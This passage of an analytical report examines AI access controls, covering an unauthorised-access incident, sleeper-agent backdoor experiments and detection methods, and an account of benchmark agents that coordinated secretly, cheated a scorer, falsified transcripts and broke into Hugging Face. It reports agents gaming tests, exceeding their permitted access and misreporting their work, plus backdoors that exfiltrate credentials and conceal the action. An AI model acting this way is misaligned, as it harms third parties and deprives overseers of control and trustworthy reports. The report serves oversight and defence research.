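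| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids | 25 |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the admission checks. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details. Those applying for Red Team Access also need evidence of their security work, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access.

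Most of this evidence concerns identity and past work. Requiring it makes a fake security firm harder to set up, but an infiltrator with a real firm and a few years of honest contracts could meet the same requirements. Anthropic therefore also relies on monitoring members' activity.

Inside the tier, automatic safeguards block fewer requests, but Anthropic knows who is making them. It keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, and the programme normally requires human review of automated safety flags. A hostile member could get a dangerous answer more easily than a member of the public, but would find it harder to remain anonymous afterwards. It is hard to say whether members face less scrutiny overall.

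Some members face less monitoring than others. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep it within the programme. Anthropic also plans to offer eligible organisations a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. The records would stay in the customer's own infrastructure, which would protect confidential work. The system was not yet generally available in early December.

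Existing members also get lighter checks than newcomers. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic said that Glasswing partners would move to the Specialized Access tier without a new approval for current models, while new applicants go through an in-depth review. The FBI's 1994 polygraph rule favoured existing members in the same way, but Anthropic's exception is easier to defend because the partners had been working with Anthropic for months and it can still withdraw their access.

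The tier now restricts less than it did in April, when the public had no access to the model at all. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, and that the Fable models have safeguards that block or limit risky work. An outsider who broke into the tier today would mainly gain the answers that those safeguards withhold.

### The unauthorised access

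On 21 April 2026, two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents. According to The Next Web, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that the access was real.

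The users reportedly got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloomberg's source said they did not use the model for cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions harmless tasks such as building simple websites. These accounts of the group's restraint seem to come from people close to it, who had good reason to play down any harm.

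In an early statement, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems or spread beyond the vendor's environment. The company does not appear to have published the investigation's result, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed the group before journalists asked about it, when the access ended, and whether anyone else had used the same route.

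The group kept its access for at least two weeks and still had it when Bloomberg published its report. As in Hanssen's case, the public evidence suggests that the group was discovered because someone talked, not through a routine check.

The group used the model on someone else's system and, as far as anyone has reported, did not copy it. Anthropic could revoke that access by closing the route the group used, but it could not have recalled a stolen copy.

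### No need to wait

The incident supports the claim that a vetted tier attracts outsiders by concentrating value. The Next Web describes the forum as a place for gathering intelligence on unreleased AI models, so the restriction was probably part of the attraction. But the outsiders seem to have been motivated by curiosity, and they might have had little interest in a model that anyone could use.

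This case does not support the claim that infiltrators gain by waiting. The group got in within a day, so it had no reason to spend months building a reputation. The person at the contractor may have worked there for a long time, but no report suggests that he or she took the job to reach the model. In the inequality comparing waiting with an immediate attack, a quick way in raises *V*, the gain from attacking at once. The Drift attackers presumably had no quick way in.

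The weak point was a supplier, which had access because it worked for Anthropic, not because it had applied to join. None of the companies Anthropic chose for Glasswing is known to have done anything wrong.

### Suppliers as part of the boundary

A company's partner list shows whom it meant to admit, but the tier also includes anyone else who can reach the model, such as testing firms and their staff. Testers may need a model before its release and with fewer safeguards than customers get, so a testing firm can be as exposed as any partner. The SolarWinds attackers also reached their targets through a trusted supplier, although they had to break into the supplier first.

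Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet, and they were running without the usual cyber safeguards. The same evaluation partner had built all four tests. It is unclear whether this partner was the contractor from the April incident.

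These cases are relevant because a supplier's mistake removed a barrier that Anthropic was counting on, although nobody infiltrated anything and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Such a mistake can also go unnoticed for months. The earliest case dates from January 2026, but Anthropic missed it in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It could do so only because it had kept the records, which is a point in favour of data retention.

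Each additional member or supplier brings more people who might share or lose a login. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access across the 40 or so companies, and that a leak "was bound to happen" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Small risks add up across many people, as they do across repeated applications to a registry. If each of 2,000 people independently had a one-in-1,000 chance (an invented figure) of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one incident would be 86 percent. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, which goes too far. One group's success shows that the boundary was weak, but not who else has crossed it.

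On the same assumption, Anthropic's current limit of 25 users for Specialized Access would reduce the yearly risk at one organisation to about 2.5 percent, but the yearly risk across 200 such organisations would remain above 99 percent. The limit is still useful because it gives investigators a short list of people to check, which the FBI lacked when it lost its Soviet sources.

The programme's rules now bring some suppliers into the tier. An organisation that relies on an outside testing firm cannot share its Red Team Access with that firm, which is supposed to apply for itself. Members of the upper two tiers must also declare that they carry out background checks and use devices that the organisation controls. But these rules apply to Anthropic's customers. Similar rules would not have covered the contractor in the April incident, because that contractor worked for Anthropic.

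### Whether restricted release is worth the trouble

The unauthorised access is weaker evidence against restricting the model than it may seem. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, the forum's members and any criminal who wanted it would have had it. A restriction that keeps out most attackers for a few months can be worthwhile even if a few people get past it.

By early June, the first 50 or so partners had used the time to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. Until the patches are out, partners hold long lists of unfixed flaws, which would be valuable to an infiltrator even without access to the model.

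Restricted access also keeps users identifiable. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access if it sees a violation of its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but they have to prove who they are each time. This makes it harder for one person to apply repeatedly under different names than in an open agent registry.

Defenders outside the tier have to protect their systems without the tools that those inside have, and they depend on Anthropic's judgement of who matters. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access.

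Members can also lose their access through no fault of their own. On 12 June the White House ordered that no foreign nationals use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by suspending both models for all users, which frustrated security teams that had begun to rely on them. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval. The episode showed that a supplier can quickly revoke access for a whole tier, but also that defenders who depend on one supplier can lose an important tool overnight.

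It is also hard to preserve the head start while keeping the group with access small. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to eventually need the most advanced security tools. If 100,000 people had access and each had the same one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, Anthropic should expect about 100 incidents a year. Better admission checks could lower that number, but the company would still need to notice misuse quickly and limit what any one account could do.

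## Sleeper-agent experiments: models that behave well until a trigger appears

The admission check for a vetted tier of AI agents must cover the language model inside each agent, as well as the people and organisations behind it. A model can pass this check with a backdoor that stays hidden until a trigger condition occurs. Since 2024, researchers have built many such sleeper models to learn whether safety training removes a backdoor and whether an inspection can find it.

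### Why a sleeper model can pass an admission check

A signature doesn't rule out a backdoor that was already in the model when the publisher signed it. A sleeper model builds a good record by doing real work until its trigger appears.

Tests can miss a trigger because it is rare. If it occurs in one of every million ordinary prompts, a tester who tries 100,000 prompts has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. If the trigger depends on something that never happens during testing, more tests of the same kind will not help.

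In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in agents that use software tools. They trained two open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, to do programming work. When the trigger appeared, the agent completed the user's task but also tried to send the user's credentials to a nonexistent outside address. On 18 standard tests, the sleeper versions of the larger model averaged within 0.6 points of the original. Those of the smaller model scored about six points lower, but a customer who saw only the scores would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

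When the trigger was present, these agents took the harmful action on at least 99.6 percent of requests, and in the main test none of their replies mentioned it. The larger and smaller models behaved alike in this respect. When the researchers showed an original model the same action in a conversation, it mentioned the action more than 90 percent of the time, so the later training caused the agents to leave it out. An operator therefore cannot rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

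### What Hubinger and colleagues found

Most of this research starts from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They built several sleeper models. One kind wrote secure code when a cue in the prompt suggested it was still in training, and inserted security flaws when the cue suggested it had been deployed. A simpler kind answered every question with an insult when its trigger appeared.

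The researchers then applied three common kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it.

Backdoors survived all three kinds of safety training, according to the summary in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026). Adversarial training could even teach a model to hide its trigger better. Safety training can correct only behaviour that appears during training, so there is little to correct in a model that behaves well throughout. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) adds that backdoors were more persistent in larger models. This is a reason for concern about today's models,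 most of which are larger still, although a trend among models from 2024 or earlier may not continue.

The experiment shows that a backdoor can last once a model has one, but not how often models have them, because the researchers planted every backdoor themselves.

The results also suggest that frequently replacing agents may give less protection against patient infiltrators than it seems to. If a company builds each new agent by retraining the previous model, the backdoor may pass from one to the next, in which case its dwell time keeps growing.

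### What each detection method needs

Researchers have since developed several ways to find backdoors. Some work before a model is admitted to a trust zone, while others can detect a backdoor only once the trigger appears.

| Method | When it can work | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | When the trigger appears | The model's internal activity |
| Trigger scanner | Before admission | The model's files |
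| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Before admission | The model's files, a clean model and a training run |
| Task comparison | Before admission | Answers and word probabilities from the model and its original version |
| High-randomness sampling | Before admission | The model's files and a way to recognise the harmful action |
| Weight comparison | Before admission | The model's files, its original version and a clean model trained the same way |
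| Action monitor | When the agent acts | The agent's actions |

Many companies use a model only through its developer's online service and have no access to its files. They can normally run only one of the methods in the table, the action monitor, and have to rely on the developer for the rest.

### Probes that read internal activity

A probe is a simple formula that reads a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes from a prompt before answering. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, researchers gave a sleeper model two short texts in which an AI was asked whether it was helpful and answered yes in one and no in the other. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. They built the probe without using the trigger or any example of the harmful behaviour.

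This probe had an AUROC of 99.3 percent, meaning that a random prompt that set off the backdoor would score higher than a random one that did not 99.3 percent of the time. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on sleeper models with other triggers and harmful behaviour. It found nothing in a model without a backdoor.

The result may depend heavily on how the researchers built the models. Even probes built from questions with plain factual answers scored up to 98.7 percent, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent. The trigger apparently changed the activations so much that many different probes could detect it. Anthropic acknowledges that this large change could be a side effect of planting the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone planning it might not show the same change.

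A probe with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. Suppose an operator sets the alarm to flag only 0.1 percent of harmless prompts. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the operator would get about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. The probe runs before the model starts to answer, which is early enough to prevent harm. But testing a model with the probe before admission can't show that the model is safe if none of the test prompts contains the trigger.

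Kumar tried a related method on a model with 360 million parameters. He compared the model's activations before and after the training that added a backdoor, and used a second network to split the differences into separate features. The best feature had no false positives, but it flagged only 25 percent of the prompts that contained the trigger.

That low figure comes from the scoring rule. Kumar flagged only the top 5 percent of prompts, or 125 of 2,500, but 500 prompts contained the trigger, so the best possible result was 25 percent. A more serious limitation is that he used the known trigger to choose the best feature, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar model could not do.

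### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Microsoft's scanner, described in the research paper "The Trigger in the Haystack", tries to recover the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that language models memorise parts of their training data, and sleeper models tend to reproduce the data used to plant the backdoor. The scanner extracts these fragments, picks out suspicious phrases and tests whether each one acts like a trigger.

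Two especially useful signs of a sleeper model are that it processes its trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt and that its answers become much less varied once the trigger is there. With many backdoors, an incomplete or slightly wrong version of the trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models (88 percent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The method requires no knowledge of the trigger and no extra training.

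Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20 percent, a test of this size would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing no false alarms. Even at a 5 percent rate, a registry that scanned 10,000 clean models would have to investigate about 500 false alarms.

Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when the response varies, as it does when the model is triggered to write insecure code. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences. Other researchers found larger gaps. In *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), the scanner flagged none of 18 poisoned models whose hidden behaviour appeared throughout one type of task, with no particular trigger phrase to recover. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on one of their own sleeper models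 and found only weak signs of memorised data.

Sun and colleagues designed a method for the cases that the scanner missed. It compares a model with the version its publisher started from on 141 types of task, and selects the three where their next-word predictions differ most. It then looks for content that appears repeatedly in the new model's answers but never in the old one's. They tested it on 216 poisoned models and report that it could identify both the affected task and the planted content, with few false positives on clean models. The method was less likely to detect a backdoor that worked only some of the time. It also requires the affected task to be on the inspector's list.

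### Activation-matched fine-tuning

In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues published a method that looks for a backdoor by comparing the suspect model with a copy trained to imitate it. To make the copy, the inspector takes a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The inspector then gives both models a wider range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' activations differ.

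The main advantage is that prompts merely related to the trigger can also stand out. One of the test models had a backdoor that responded to people obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not set it off, but they still came first in a ranking of 518 groups of prompts, which would show an inspector where to look more closely.

The researchers tested eight models with backdoors and scored how high the relevant groups ranked, with 1 being a perfect ranking. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest score was for another team's reconstruction of one of Hubinger's sleeper models. In the weaker cases, an inspector would have to read many irrelevant prompts.

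The method works poorly when the trigger resembles a password, because no ordinary prompts are related to it. Haselhorst and colleagues included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An AI model judged which groups were relevant. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that companies use for difficult work. Each inspection requires its own training run and a person to interpret the ranking.

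When the researchers retrained the Harry Potter model to evade the method, its backdoor went from always working to working at most 48 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but a backdoor that works half the time could still do serious damage, and they tried this on only one model.

### Monitoring what an agent does

The agents in the SilentCall study had to take an action to do harm, which gave a monitor a chance to stop them. Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-stage monitor. A small, fast program first rates every action as safe, suspicious or critical. A language model then reads the conversation around each critical action and decides whether the user's request justified it.

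In a test on 10,007 actions, the recommended version caught every harmful action and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of legitimate ones, with an average delay of about half a second. The first stage alone also caught every harmful action but wrongly flagged 16.35 percent of legitimate ones. When the researchers used a smaller language model for the second stage, it approved two harmful actions that the first stage had flagged.

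The monitor detected every harmful action, but each was the same command in a different conversation, so the test does not show how well it would detect other harmful commands. The false-alarm rate of 1.73 percent was measured on a much wider variety of actions. If 200 agents each took 1,000 actions a day, that rate would produce about 3,460 false alarms daily, probably enough to cause approval fatigue in human reviewers.

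Pallakonda and colleagues also tested three methods that an operator could use before admitting a model. The first gives the model ordinary requests while making its choices more random than usual. At the most random setting, the sleeper models took the harmful action on 2 to 4 percent of requests, even without the trigger. A clean model never did so in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2 percent, 200 requests would give an inspector a 98 percent chance of seeing the action at least once. However, an inspector would not know which action to look for, as the researchers did.

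The second method measures how far training has moved a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. On the main measure, the sleeper models' weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as those of clean models that the researchers had trained in the same way. An outside inspector would also have to train a clean model for comparison, and a dishonest publisher could falsify the training description the inspector would work from.

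The third method, comparing scores on four standard tests of safety and factual accuracy, did not work. On one test, the sleeper models scored higher than the clean one. These tests measure average behaviour, which hardly changes if the harmful behaviour appears only with the trigger.

Some published scores rest on very little data. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.5 percent accuracy for a detector that analyzes a model's answers, but the test covered 40 answers from one sleeper model. The paper's listed counts also don't match its reported detection rate.

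Screening the training data would catch some backdoors before a model learned them, but two studies from autumn 2026 found limits to this too. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data could pass an automated screen and still make a small research model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of poisoned data can depend on the data it is mixed with, so checking a dataset on its own can miss a backdoor.

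### Two hundred agents and one model

A company can run hundreds of agents on copies of one model, and every copy has the same flaws. This changes the risk even if the average number of failures stays the same.

Suppose one vetted tier has 200 agents built on independent models, each with a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw. Another has 200 copies of a single model, which has the same 1 percent chance. The expected number of flawed agents in each tier is two (200 × 0.01).

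| | 200 independent agents | 200 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of flawed agents | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that none are flawed | 13% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more are flawed | About 1 in 25,000 | 1% |
| Chance that all 200 are flawed | Practically zero | 1% |

The operator should expect a few bad members among independent agents and can prepare for them. If the agents are copies, probably none will be bad, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 200 could fail together. They would fail together only if the trigger reached all of them, and the damage each one did would depend on its permissions.

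Copies can be the better choice when a single flawed agent could cause the worst possible loss, for example by leaking a secret that all the agents know. The independent tier has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one flawed agent, compared with 1 percent for the tier of copies. Copies are also easier to inspect, since one thorough examination covers all of them.

Independence is more valuable when the damage grows with the number of flawed agents or when agents check one another. Suppose every payment needs approval from two agents, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a hidden flaw. The chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent, but still 1 in 100 if they are copies. A second approval from a copy therefore gives no protection against a hidden flaw, just as a second signature gives none when both signers rely on the same misleading description.

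Revocation is also harder with copies. An operator that finds a flaw in one of 200 independent agents can remove that agent and keep the other 199 working. If the agents are copies, the operator has to suspend all of them, and may hesitate because that would stop the company's work.

Most real tiers would fall between these extremes, because agents often share origins. If half of each agent's 1 percent risk came from a shared base model and half from its own later training, the expected number of flawed agents would still be about two. The chance that all 200 were flawed would be 0.5 percent. Agents built on unrelated models can also fail together, for instance if they all use an add-on that changes after approval.

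A good inspection greatly reduces the risk in the tier of copies. If Microsoft's 88 percent detection rate applied to real attacks, a model that passed the scan would have about a 0.12 percent chance of a hidden flaw, down from 1 percent. If the flaw were a kind the scanner could not detect, the chance that all 200 agents had it would stay at 1 percent.

### Planted backdoors and aims acquired in training

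A model might behave well and then turn harmful because someone planted a backdoor in it, as Hubinger and colleagues did, or because it acquired an unintended harmful aim during training. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* illustrates the second case with a model that has a secret goal and behaves well in testing because it understands that its developers would otherwise shut it down.

The distinction affects which checks can help. Someone has to plant a backdoor, so it helps to know who trained the model and who has changed it since. The backdoor may also leave traces of the data used to plant it, which Microsoft's scanner searches for. Nobody plants an acquired aim, so an honest developer could pass every identity check and publish the model without knowing about the problem, and there might be no fixed trigger to recover.

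**Evidence for planted backdoors.** The laboratory evidence is strong, since many research groups have built working sleeper models. Evidence from outside the laboratory is thin, and Matsuoka found no complete dormant attack on public record as of August 2026. He also warns that a backdoor researchers add to a company's model is not evidence that the company planted one. Malicious code hidden in a model's files is a different, more familiar danger, which ordinary malware scanners can look for.

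Haselhorst and colleagues examined two publicly released models from Chinese companies. Prompts about politically sensitive topics in China stood out clearly in one, Qwen2.5, and only weakly in the other, from DeepSeek. This suggests that released models can treat particular topics in unusual ways. But the method could not show whether anyone had planned this, and the researchers don't claim that anyone had.

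Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. When researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) later reported the same effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks while Anthropic was training it. When researchers had it help with safety work in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

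These models resemble a model that has acquired an aim more than sleeper models do, because nobody trained them directly on the wider misbehaviour. But they were easier to catch, because a model that gives malicious answers to unrelated questions will probably do so in an ordinary test, whereas a patient infiltrator would not.

In summer 2026, Anthropic searched for harmful behaviour by AI agents in simulations, using models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. It found various harmful behaviours. Because this was a deliberate search under controlled conditions, the findings show what the models can do, not how often they do it in normal work.

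In four real incidents, Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests, but these incidents are not evidence of a hidden aim. The models were trying to complete the tests, and nothing suggests that they had behaved well beforehand to gain trust. To show that a model had been waiting, investigators would need evidence from before the harmful act, such as internal activity or written reasoning that showed it planning to act later.

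## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

Researchers planted the backdoors in the sleeper models they studied, so those models cannot show whether AI agents in real use become infiltrators. The best-documented case of agents acting against the people who ran them was in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They abused systems that OpenAI trusted, but they had not spent time earning that trust.

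### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. It ran them without some of the safeguards that customers' models have, so it could measure the models' full abilities.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research later investigated the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board through a trusted internal service. The agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About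 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is publicly available.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the models or datasets it distributes to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
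|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the internal service |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the service offline after an outage |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents start the main message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
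| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the break-in to its own agents |

### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they found one that would have given any of them a passing score.

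The agents kept looking because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring system would also check how they got the answer. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI was not using, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scoring system, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

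The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to do so.

More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined the attack. This resembles the risk that many copies of one model will all fail together. But the agents were also reading one another's messages, so a shared flaw may not be the whole explanation. OpenAI believes that training its models to work in teams encouraged them to collaborate where they were not supposed to.

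The agents also had to work out whom to trust. On 13 July one of them accidentally posted under another's name, and some began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and the investigators counted 429 signed messages. One agent appears to have acted on a signed message without verifying the signature. Verifying it would have confirmed who sent the message, but not whether the instruction was safe to follow.

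### Missed warnings and how the attack ended

OpenAI had several opportunities to intervene earlier. An internal team noticed agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym test, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the internal service. OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the agents' messages, and restarted the tests two days later. New agents were exchanging messages within about a day.

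OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why these messages mattered. The FBI had a similar problem with Hanssen, whose colleagues noticed warning signs that nobody put together.

Investigators could not establish why most of the attack ended. Early on 12 July, many agents on the board stopped running at the same time, and all 11 of the attack's main coordinators stopped by then or soon afterwards. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, when agents were breaking into more of its internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents were able to read 956 of the company's stored secrets.

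The agents were in Hugging Face's production systems for about two days, and 11 days passed between the start of the main board and the alert on 19 July. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May, about ten weeks before OpenAI shut the tests down, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running only since 7 July at the earliest, so none of them had waited ten weeks.

### What the investigators could not examine

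Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their study to dates that excluded the first notes in May and the later break-in to its own systems. It could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

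They needed this access because they had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long for people to read in the time available. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception, but could not rule it out.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, falsifying entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to notice. When agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare, weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people, and OpenAI reached a similar conclusion.

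Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI judged the agents more harshly. Common Dreams quotes their view that "The goal wasn’t just to cheat, but to hide it." That fairly describes how the agents treated the scorer. Common Dreams also says the agents were hiding from OpenAI's human workers, which the investigation does not establish. The difference may matter little in practice, because a false record can also mislead anyone who relies on it.

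According to CyberScoop, Senator Hawley accused OpenAI of not giving the outside investigators more details and resources. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants outside experts in future to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

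That access would help establish how the same model would behave if it had more to gain by waiting, which the transcripts don't settle. METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, but the total includes faked results and escapes from test environments, so it is not a count of infiltrators.

### Trusted systems, not earned trust

The Hugging Face case gives little support to the claim that infiltrators gain by waiting. OpenAI had created the agents and placed them inside its systems, so they didn't have to pass an admission check or have a good record. They attacked Hugging Face within four days of the tests restarting. They were working toward a passing score on a task that would soon end, so a better opportunity several months later would have been useless to them.

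The case supports the claim that scrutiny can be lower inside a trusted environment. The research environment did not have the automatic review that OpenAI offers customers. OpenAI's preliminary tests suggest that this review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs the company examined. But OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to test the models, not because the agents had behaved well.

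OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. This is evidence of persistence, or continuing to try after failing. A patient infiltrator instead passes up harm it could do now in order to do more later. One agent came slightly closer to this when it considered keeping a method from the others until it had used the method itself, partly so that nobody would fix the flaw first, but it would probably have waited only a short time.

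Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot". It is a strong warning about how quickly agents can coordinate and how far they may go to complete a task, but it provides little evidence about their patience. Kai Gritun, the agent that built a record of useful code contributions in two weeks, came closer to earning trust, but nobody has shown that it meant to abuse that trust.

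### Smaller incidents at Anthropic

Claude models have broken into other organisations' systems during security tests, but those incidents were much smaller. According to Matsuoka, the three that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 involved six test runs.

When the models had trouble reaching their simulated targets, they found real systems and at first treated them as part of the exercise. They were trying to complete it, whereas the Hugging Face attackers mainly wanted to learn how to fool a scorer. One older model kept attacking after receiving evidence that the system was real, but Anthropic's newest model at the time stopped when it recognised that the system was real.

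Two of the organisations Anthropic contacted had not detected the activity. An intrusion can therefore go unnoticed even when the agent is not waiting for anything, so a long dwell time is not by itself evidence of patience.

In one of the three incidents, a Claude model published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. If an agent can cause that much harm as a stranger, it may have no reason to build a reputation first, because the gain from attacking immediately (*V* in the inequality that compares it with waiting) is already high.

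### What Matsuoka's review looked for

Matsuoka found no complete dormant attack on public record as of 5 August 2026. He counted an attack as complete only if AI agents carried a hidden harmful rule, behaved normally until a signal activated it, and then caused widespread damage that their operators could not contain.

He found experiments or incidents that demonstrated each part separately. This does not show that the whole would work, because the parts may not work together. To avoid overstating the evidence, he distinguishes controlled experiments, observations of real systems, confirmed incidents and hypotheses. He classes the Hugging Face break-in as a confirmed intrusion by autonomous agents, but not as the activation of a hidden backdoor.

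Matsuoka's definition requires widespread damage, so his finding does not rule out smaller cases. An agent that behaved well for a year and then stole one valuable file, for example, would be a patient infiltrator but would not meet the definition.

The absence of public cases is also better evidence that few attacks have happened than that few agents are waiting, because an agent that has not yet acted may leave nothing to report. If ten complete attacks had taken place and each had an even chance of becoming public, the chance that none would be known is about 0.1 percent. With three attacks it is 12.5 percent, so a few could have gone unreported.

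### What longer-running agents with memory would change

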